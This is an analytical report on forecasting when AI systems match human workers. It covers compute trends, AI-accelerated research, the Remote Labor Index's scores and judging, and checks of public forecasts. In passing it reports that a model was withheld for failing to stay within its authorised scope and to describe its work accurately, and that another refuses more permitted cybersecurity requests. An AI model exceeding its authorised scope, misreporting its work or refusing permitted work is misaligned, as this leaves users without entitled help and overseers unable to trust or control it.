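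Even if the true share were twice as high, the run would be a small part of the cost of office work like GDPval's. Reviewing that work costs about 24 percent of the expert's price. If a run costs 3 percent and succeeds 50 percent of the time, the total is 77 percent of the human cost, almost all of it for people's time.

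## What has to hold for the trend to continue

A trend line describes the years behind it. A forecaster who extends the line to a crossing date assumes that those conditions will last:

- Computing power, money and the other inputs to AI development keep growing as fast as before.
- Each increase in inputs keeps producing as much progress.
- The tasks that models still fail resemble those they have already learned to do.
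- Developers keep releasing models soon after training them.

Extrapolation can also give dates that are too late. If AI starts to speed up AI research, progress could be faster than any trend fitted to the period when people did most of the work.

### Computing power, money and electricity

Exponential growth in inputs drives most of the trends in AI scores. In its study of AI in 2030, Epoch AI estimated how fast the main inputs were growing in 2025 and what that growth implies for 2030. The chip multiple in the last column is the yearly rate compounded over five years.

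| Input | Growth per year | If growth continues to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training the largest models | 4–5 times | 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Capacity of all leading AI chips in use | 2.3 times | About 60 times the 2025 level |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Probably more AI-generated data, images and video |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3 times | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
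| Electricity for frontier AI | 2.1 times | Gigawatts for the largest models |

A chip cluster large enough for such a model would cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI found no compelling reason why this growth couldn't last until 2030. It thought the trend was most likely to be broken by a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or power, or the automation of AI research. The first two would usually delay the date when AI's scores match those of graduates or workers, and the third would bring it forward.

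Training compute can't grow faster than chip capacity forever. In 2025, a frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI chip capacity while it ran. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and capacity grows 2.3 times a year, as Epoch AI projected, that share doubles every year and reaches 100 percent in about five and a half years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that capacity has since grown about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the share would reach 100 percent in about 12 years.

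Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. The cancelled projects are worth less than half the expected cost of one leading cluster in 2030, so they don't yet break the trend.

Outsiders may not notice a break in the trend quickly, because companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Nobody can calculate a growth rate from that number without knowing how long the training took.

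### From slower growth to a later date

Cunningham and colleagues supply figures that link these inputs to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is one source of progress. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the two are interchangeable, then:

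ECI points per year = 6.5 × (ln of yearly growth in compute + ln of yearly growth in efficiency)

Compute grows about 4.5 times a year and efficiency about 3 times, so the formula gives 6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10), or 17 points a year. The measured pace since September 2024 has been 14 points a year, which is close for a rough calculation. If those 14 points are divided in the same proportions, about 8 come from compute and 6 from efficiency.

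Suppose a human group scores 28 points above the best current model. If AI scores rise by 14 points a year, AI would reach the group's score in two years. The table shows how the wait changes with the inputs.

| Scenario | ECI points per year | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue as now | 14 | 2.0 |
| Compute grows only 2 times a year | 9.6 | 2.9 |
| Compute stops growing | 5.9 | 4.7 |
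| Efficiency improves twice as fast | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Efficiency improves twice as fast, and compute grows only 2 times a year | 15.5 | 1.8 |

As the last row shows, the line can stay steady even if its causes change, because a slowdown in compute and a speed-up in research could roughly cancel out.

The estimated wait of 4.7 years may be too short. Some research finds that new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. It is also uncertain how much of the progress comes from compute and how much from efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency across the whole training process improves by 3.5 or 10 times a year. At 10 times, efficiency would account for about 60 percent of progress instead of 42 percent, and a shortage of chips would matter less.

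### Erdil's objection: the remaining tasks may be different

Erdil, who prefers to forecast from the difficulty of the tasks, cites a 2016 table in the *Harvard Business Review* that listed what AI could and couldn't do. Programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images don't appear in it. A forecaster in 2016 who extended the abilities in that table would have missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

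Erdil thinks economists have made similar mistakes. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. He assumed that language models can affect about 20 percent of tasks and that automating only 23 percent of those would be profitable, so his estimate counts savings on less than 5 percent of all tasks. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for slightly better versions of existing models, but not for systems that learn to do work that current models can't.

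Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs passed that total in about 2023, but he argues that AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, a limit set by thermodynamics, while AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. Erdil treats each power of ten as equally likely to be enough, which gives developers a chance of up to 20 percent of finding such an algorithm by then. He halves this to 10 percent to account for uncertainty about the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

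That calculation depends heavily on treating every power of ten as equally likely, and the next model's scores can't confirm or refute it. But the historical examples are strong evidence against using a list of what AI does today to predict which tasks it will do in ten years.

The best reply is that a forecaster can predict total progress without knowing which method will produce it. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, while the field moved from image classifiers to language models and then to models that reason at length before answering. Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen by about the same amount each time compute has been multiplied by a given factor, across many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of computation while answering. Reasoning models arrived once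 the underlying models were large enough for the new training to work.

However, the ECI's acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models suggests that a change of method can alter even an aggregate trend. An index also contains little information about tasks on which every model scores near zero. The reply therefore supports a forecast of the ECI better than a forecast for one unsolved benchmark.

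Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. A forecaster can reasonably use the trend when AI scores 40 percent on a benchmark and the target is two years away. But when AI scores 1 percent, a straight line may give a date decades too late if a new method suddenly makes the tasks solvable. The line will give a date that is too early if the remaining tasks depend on reliability and acting in the real world, which Epoch AI lists among AI's persistent weaknesses.

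### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI already does some of the work of building its successors. InfoCity reports that OpenAI said earlier models played a substantial part in training GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first public model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement in its risk framework, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). That level reflects what the model can contribute to research and doesn't measure how much faster the company is progressing.

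Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, which the researchers consider very likely too high. In an Anthropic test, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

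According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to 3. The estimate concerns an unreleased model. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace, and it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its risk threshold for automating research. thezvi argues that the company can't be confident of this, given METR's figure. The estimate is compatible with a pace slightly below double or well above it, so it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled.

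The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's version of the ECI doesn't settle the question either, because faster research is only one possible cause. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up with OpenAI in abilities and resources. In the formula above, speeding up efficiency gains 1.9-fold would raise the ECI's yearly gain by only about 40 percent, because compute would grow no faster. Either something else also contributed to the acceleration, or the formula gives research too little weight.

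A speed-up can be useful without being able to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when better AI is enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The forecast assumes that both triple each year, so the return is 1. Each ECI point must then add at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if AI had made research four times as productive over that range, the gain would average only 9 percent per point. A doubling, the top of METR's survey range, would give about 4 percent per point.

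The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is fragile. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate the researchers cite, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent a point. That 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19 percent a point, already above the threshold.

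Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls to 55 percent of what it was, but further gains on that step can never bring it below 50 percent, so progress would then depend on the other step. AI might also speed up work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, much more than work that needs judgment. Then the crossing date for a coding benchmark would come earlier, while the date for managing a project would hardly change.

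A forecaster also cannot identify a self-sustaining acceleration from the slope of the trend alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that feedback can become strong enough to sustain an acceleration before any acceleration is visible. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is.

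The crossing date depends more on the size of the speed-up than on what it is called. If efficiency starts improving twice as fast and compute keeps growing, the two-year wait in the earlier example falls to 1.4 years. A speed-up that keeps growing would shorten the wait further. But a trend fitted to data from 2025 and 2026 already includes any help AI gave researchers in those years, so applying METR's full factor of 1.9 to that trend would count some of the gain twice.

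### Pauses and withheld models

Forecasters usually plot each score at the model's release date. This is a good measure of what laboratories can do only if the delay between training and release is short and steady, and in 2026 it was neither.

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at describing its work to users. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A series of scores from public models therefore omits GPT-6.1 Astra.

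OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, and only recently resumed after cutting off their internet access. A training pause can look the same as a withheld release on a chart of release dates, but it slows progress itself rather than only hiding it from the public record.

So far, the effect on the long-term trend seems small. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that it might be OpenAI's last major model for a while, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed about 11 weeks later. The newer model was level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to thezvi. At 14 points a year, a two-month delay amounts to about 2.3 points, which is within the uncertainty of a typical score.

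A constant delay between training and release moves the trend line to a later date without changing its slope. A growing delay also makes progress look slower. Suppose laboratories gain 14 points in a year, but the delay grows from one month to four over that year. The public sees the 14 points over 15 months, a pace of 11.2 a year. A 28-point gap would then appear to take two and a half years to close instead of two.

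Some models never reach the public. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reports in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* that the Hugging Face break-in in July mainly involved an internal OpenAI research model that the company had never meant to release. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave METR an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

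Safeguards can also make a public model do worse than its predecessor on work that the company permits. In one of OpenAI's internal tests on browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But according to Infobae, OpenAI says the newer model is less useful for permitted cybersecurity tasks because it refuses more requests. Scores on a benchmark that counts refusals as failures could therefore fall while the models' ability rises.

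Release dates are still the right choice for an employer, who can't use an unreleased model. A forecast of what laboratories can do should use the date when a model finished training or when evaluators first tested it, if the company discloses either. The forecaster should label the two series separately, because a model that only approved organisations can use belongs only in the laboratory series.

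### Signs that an assumption is failing

The last column gives the direction in which the true date moves relative to the extended line.

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing 4–5 times a year | Widespread data centre cancellations, chip or power shortages, or falling investment | Later |
| Each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding about 15 ECI points | Models trained with far more compute gain fewer points than earlier ones did | Later |
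| The remaining tasks resemble those already solved | The average rises, but the same group of tasks stays near zero | Later |
| No new method suddenly opens up unsolved tasks | Scores on several neglected tasks jump from near zero within one or two releases | Earlier |
| AI speeds up research no more than it did during the fitted period | Efficiency gains accelerate at several companies without faster growth in staff or compute | Earlier |
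| Developers release models soon after training | Outside evaluators report on unreleased models that are well ahead of public ones | Earlier for laboratories, later for buyers if delays keep growing |

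## Testing forecasts against later results

A trend line usually looks convincing beside the scores that a forecaster used to draw it. When there are only two scores, a straight line, a logit line and an exponential curve all pass through both exactly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one of them. A held-out test does. The forecaster fits the trend to early results, predicts later ones, and compares the predictions with what happened:

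1. Before looking at the later results, write down the benchmark, the rule for including models and the curve.
2. Choose a cut-off date and fit the curve to the scores from before it.
3. Predict the score of each later record-setting model on the day of its release.
4. Compare the errors with those of a very simple rule, such as assuming that scores will not change.
5. Repeat with other cut-off dates, since one good prediction may be luck.

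The Remote Labor Index (RLI) suits such a test because its best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, or at the data company Scale AI. The tasks are projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects through the freelance platform Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. It excluded physical work, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take months to judge. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

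For each project, an AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human judges then independently compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

Scale Labs reports 94.4 percent agreement between judges, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every project fails. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. Agreement of 94.4 percent would be much stronger evidence for a model that passes 40 percent of projects, because judges accepting projects at random at that rate would agree only about half the time.

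The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. For example, the launch score of 2.5 percent is six projects. Scale Labs says the leaderboard uses only the 230 private projects, not the ten it has released, but 2.5 percent of 230 is not a whole number. If the scores include the ten public projects, a model that saw them in training could gain up to four percentage points.

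### The series of scores

The table lists some of the record scores.

| Model or agent | Date | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 (benchmark launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some articles report that Fable 5 passed 16.1 percent of projects, which matches 35 passes out of 218. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If the model had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 percent, which matches 38 passes out of 240.

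The last two scores come from a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. They are less certain than the earlier results because Anthropic sells both models and the table doesn't list their harness or budget. In the same table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent. Both were released in September. The series uses the dates of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and its Fable 5.2 announcement.

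### Three curves, three predictions

Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2026 fitted each curve to the launch score and Fable 5's 15.8 percent. The two scores are 222 days apart, from 30 October 2025 to 9 June 2026. The straight line rises by 0.060 percentage points a day. The logistic curve rises by 0.0090 logits a day, from −3.66 to −1.67. The exponential curve doubles every 83 days.

Opus 5.5 came out 105 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out in November, 153 days after Fable 5. For the November date, the logit line gives −1.67 + 153 × 0.0090 = −0.30, or a score of 43 percent. The top row of the next table shows the result of a similar test with an earlier cut-off, using a line fitted to the launch score and Opus 4.6's score.

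| Scores in the fit | Model predicted | Straight line | Logit line | Exponential | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 | 6% | 8% | 8% | 15.8% |
| Launch and Fable 5 | Opus 5.5 | 22% | 33% | 38% | 21.3% |
| Launch and Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 | 25% | 43% | 57% | 41.3% |

In September, the straight line was within a point of Opus 5.5's score, while the logit line was 11 points too high. A forecaster who then discarded the logit line and relied on the straight one would have forecast 16 points too low seven weeks later, when the logit line was off by little more than a point. Someone who first looked at the data in November could just as easily conclude from the logit line's match that AI progress follows an S-curve.

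If a forecaster chooses the curve after seeing the held-out score, that score becomes part of the fit and can no longer test the curve. The forecaster then has to wait for the next model. Averaged over both dates, the logit line missed by 6 points and the straight line by 9, a difference far too small to show which is better. The exponential missed by 16 points on average, slightly more than a forecast that the score would stay at 15.8 percent. The exponential would also pass 100 percent in January 2027.

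With the February cut-off, all three curves predicted at most about half of Fable 5's actual score. Only ten projects had passed by then, up from six at launch, so four projects determined the slope.

Progress was also uneven. The rate rose by 2 points in about three months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, then by 23 points in ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. No smooth curve would have predicted both changes, so a forecast for a particular release should allow for large jumps even when the long-run trend is right.

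A forecaster could also pick the benchmark after the fact. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi singles out the RLI result as a large and important gain, but lists several tests on which the model barely improved. The model's partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.1, a computer-use test, rose from 87 to 89 percent, and its score on a benchmark of legal work rose from 6.4 to 7.2 percent. Opus 5.5 remained slightly ahead of it on two comparisons of finished office work. Anyone who chose the RLI in November because it had risen sharply would probably overestimate how fast AI was improving at other work.

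### The harness changed during the series

At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. It worked either through a command line or in an environment with a mouse and keyboard, and the leaderboard used whichever gave the better score. For the models it tested in the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety used a much stronger setup:

- Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding tools, with the ability to operate graphical programs added.
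- Each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip where needed, and up to 24 hours per project.
- The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.
- A separate "critic" agent opened the finished files and listed faults, and the working agent revised them until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

Scale Labs found incomplete work in 35.7 percent of the early failures and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6 percent. The critic probably helped with these faults, which agents can fix once they notice them. Poor quality, the most common fault at 45.6 percent, may be harder to repair.

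No published result separates the effect of the new setup from the effect of better models. That would require running an old agent in the new setup or Fable 5 in the old one. If the launch agent would have scored 5 percent instead of 2.5 percent with the newer tools, the logit line's forecast for November would fall from 43 to 31 percent, because that difference is large in logits. The straight line's forecast would fall only from 25 to 23 percent.

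Using only the summer results avoids the old harness but leaves too short a period to extrapolate from. GPT-5.5 came out 47 days before Fable 5 and scored 6.3 percent. A logit line through those two models' scores predicts 85 percent for November, twice the actual score. It would be better to rerun two or three old models whenever the harness changes, so that the forecaster can measure how much the change shifts scores.

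The launch scores were also so close to zero that the automation rate contained little information. Scale Labs publishes an Elo rating for this reason. Judges compare two AI deliverables for the same project and decide which is more complete and better made, with human work fixed at a rating of 1,000. These ratings rose steadily while AI systems were still failing almost every project. When a benchmark's scores are near zero, a forecaster could fit a trend to such ratings first and wait until more attempts pass before fitting one to the percentage scores.

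### The missing human score

Forecasting a parity date for the RLI requires a human automation rate, which the benchmark doesn't have. To measure it, the team would have to hire a second group of freelancers to do the same projects and have the judges compare the second group's work with the original freelancers' work.

The human pass rate would certainly be below 100 percent. As on GDPval, a group as good as the people who produced the original work would pass somewhat more than half the time, because ties count as passes. But the team had filtered the original work for quality, which would lower the rate. The table shows what different human pass rates would imply, using lines through the launch score and Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent.

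| Human automation rate | Straight line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Already reached | Already reached |
| 50% | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| 70% | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| 90% | February 2028 | August 2027 |

AI may therefore have matched freelancers on these projects in November 2026, or it may still be more than a year from doing so. Testing a second group on even 50 projects would narrow this range more than another year of model scores would.

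The human times that the team recorded don't let a forecaster convert a model's time horizon into an automation rate. Success falls with length on METR's tasks, but on the RLI it stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. For example, current models struggle to transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours.

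### When AI judges the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human judges' 3.3 percent. It then tested the judge on two newer models that it had not used to set the threshold.

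| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's rates were 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer decide which of two models is better, but it is unsuitable for forecasting a crossing date. With human judges, the gain from the launch score to Opus 4.8 is 5.8 points. Using the AI judge's score for Opus 4.8 instead raises the gain to 16.3 points.

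The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge fails because judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it. Dividing the AI judge's rates by a fixed factor would not correct the error, because it was close to zero for the older AI models and differed between the two newer ones.

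### Public forecasts and their results

Most widely quoted forecasts concern something broader than one benchmark, and whether they came true often depends on their wording. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made three dated predictions in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave his in an interview with the *Financial Times* in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked panels of experts and superforecasters for probabilities since 2022, and its researchers also published the ForecastBench extrapolation. The next table lists the claims, closely paraphrased, with their status in late November 2026.

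| Forecast | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser: models can work autonomously for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Correct at 50 percent success, not at 80 percent |
| Schrittwieser: at least one model matches human experts across many industries | End of 2026 | Correct on GDPval, unclear on the RLI |
| Schrittwieser: models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
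| Suleyman: AI fully automates most white-collar tasks done at a computer within 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 panels: 2.3 percent (superforecasters) and 8.6 percent (experts) chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | End of 2025 | It happened in July 2025 |
| ForecastBench extrapolation: parity with superforecasters, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028 | November 2026 | Probably reached by July 2026, though disputed |

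Whether Schrittwieser's mid-2026 prediction was correct depends on the required success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 17.4 hours at 50 percent success but only 3.1 hours at 80 percent. It is fair to count the prediction as correct because Schrittwieser was extending METR's 50 percent trend. However, few employers would say that a worker who fails half of all day-long assignments can work alone for a day.

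The prediction about experts is also easier to satisfy on one benchmark than another. GPT-5.2 passed the experts on GDPval's 44 occupations in December 2025. On the RLI, judges still rate the best model's work below the professional's on 59 percent of projects. The phrase "many industries" leaves unclear which kind of evidence counts. The 2027 prediction is similarly vague, because "frequently" and "many" could describe results that already exist.

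Suleyman's forecast is bolder because "fully automates" implies that people no longer do the work. The RLI can test only part of it. Both lines in the parity table pass 50 percent by February 2027, so an AI could soon complete most of the index's projects while people still do most office work. Judging the forecast fairly will require evidence from workplaces, and Suleyman did not specify which evidence.

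Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance. Events rated that unlikely sometimes happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove poor judgment. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. It is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Both groups were badly wrong on this question, and the superforecasters' general record did not make them better at predicting AI. Only an average over many questions would show whether they usually underestimate AI.

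The ForecastBench extrapolation did much better. Its central date was about four months too late, and the result fell well within the interval. However, the interval was more than two years wide, so the result was unlikely to fall outside it.

#### Forecasts that moved, and AI 2027

The median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and about 2033 in early 2026. The expected wait grew from roughly six years to seven, although more than a year had passed. It is too early to say whether either date is wrong. Revising a forecast is sensible when the evidence changes, but a reader should record when each forecast was made, because the current median alone doesn't show that the predicted date has moved later.

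The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. One prediction was that AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the record that August was 74.9 percent.

At 65 percent of the predicted pace, progress takes about one and a half times as long. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI outperforming the best human programmers 23 months later, in March 2027. At the slower pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. The conversion is rough because the 65 percent figure combines measures that matter to different degrees, and because it assumes a constant pace, whereas in the scenario AI speeds up its own development. The programming milestone is not yet due.

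It helps that the authors published numbers others could check and graded them before the main deadline. But they chose how to combine the measures, so an outside grader might get a different percentage. Published grades are also a biased sample of forecasts, because people are more likely to grade famous forecasts, or their own successful ones, than forgotten ones.

### How to state the uncertainty

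A forecast should include at least three kinds of uncertainty. One is sampling error, which an interval around the fitted line can describe. The RLI's 240 projects are only a sample of freelance work, so Fable 5's score of 15.8 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 21 percent. The launch score has an interval of about 1 to 5 percent. Carrying both errors through the logit line gives a November forecast of 43 percent, with an interval of 25 to 63 percent.

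That calculation treats the errors in the two scores as independent, which isn't quite true because both agents attempted the same projects. It is still a useful warning that the two early scores could barely distinguish the curves, since the straight line's forecast of 25 percent lies at the edge of the logit line's interval.

The interval also assumes that the logit line is the right curve and the launch is the right starting point. To show how much those choices matter, a forecaster can publish several reasonable versions. The table gives forecasts for Fable 5.2's release date from versions that all end with Fable 5's score but start from different results. It includes Manus 1.0, which also scored 2.5 percent, because that model came out in March 2025 and a strict series dates each score by the model's release rather than the test.

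| First score in the fit | Straight line | Logit line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0, March 2025 | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| Benchmark launch, October 2025 | 25% | 43% | 57% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 30% | 53% | 82% |

The forecasts for a date only five months ahead range from 20 to 82 percent, and the actual score was 41.3 percent. The range isn't a confidence interval, since the nine versions are not equally plausible and nobody has assigned probabilities to them. A forecaster can give less weight to the exponential because it soon exceeds 100 percent. But leaving out the March 2025 row because its forecasts were too low would again be choosing the method after seeing the result.

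Even this range assumes that progress continues in the same way. The forecaster should therefore make a separate allowance for a break in the trend, such as a long pause in training or a new method that suddenly solves neglected tasks. Suppose the fitted lines give a 95 percent chance that AI will reach a certain score by June 2027. The forecaster thinks there is a 15 percent chance of a serious slowdown, which would reduce the chance to 40 percent. The overall chance is:

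0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 40% = 87%

The 15 percent is a judgment, and publishing it separately lets readers who expect a slowdown use a higher number. A similar allowance for faster progress matters if the forecast also gives an earliest date.

Past held-out tests are the best guide to how large these allowances should be. On GDPval, all three later scores were above the 90 percent interval from the early models. If the intervals had been right and the results independent, the chance of this would have been less than one in a thousand. The results were not independent, because a change in the pace of progress would affect all three, but a forecaster with that record should still widen the next interval considerably.

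For the RLI, a complete forecast could read: "There is an 87 percent probability that the best automation rate, measured with human judges and the summer 2026 harness, will reach 50 percent by the end of June 2027. This probability accounts for a 15 percent chance of a serious slowdown." The forecaster should publish the scores, curves and starting dates with the forecast, and say who will check the result. If the harness changes before then, the forecaster should record scores from the new harness as a separate series, even if they would make the forecast correct.

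## What a benchmark score says about doing the job

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that it did so on only 6.3 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Someone who saw only one of these scores might expect the model to replace office staff or think it nearly useless, depending on which score they saw.

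Part of the gap comes from the different kinds of work the benchmarks test. Most GDPval assignments end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, while many RLI projects end in a 3D model or a video. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that the RLI team used only projects whose results people can evaluate visually, so the benchmark leans towards multimedia. GDPval is therefore the better guide for an accounting firm and the RLI for an animation studio.

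Neither score covers a whole job, however, because both benchmarks supply a complete brief and all the files.

### Finding the context and understanding the request

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests whether AI can find the facts it needs. Its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, and the agent has to search thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria of any model, but it met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50 percent.

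Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that become clear only from combining several sources. Employers may struggle more with the second kind of failure, because a reviewer who hasn't read the same files is unlikely to notice it.

Requests at work can also be vague. A manager who asks for "a quick look at sales" may want one number or ten slides, and a colleague who knows the manager will usually guess correctly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted, and often does more than the user asked. This is a blogger's judgment, not a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that scores higher on hard problems will also understand requests better.

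A benchmark can make vague requests harder to handle than they are at work. A graduate can ask the manager what "quick" means, but an agent that has to finish without asking questions must guess. A model that knows when to ask could therefore be more useful in an office than you would expect from its score. But work can also be harder than a benchmark, because clients change their minds and colleagues disagree about what they need. The RLI doesn't measure how well AI handles this, because it leaves out work that involves talking to the client.

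### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Some recent tests include more of the work around a task. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own work to AI agents. His method, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, is to choose tasks that people regularly do at work, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

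Epoch AI later extended the test to five categories of its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI graded them with a rubric based on what it expects of employees. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

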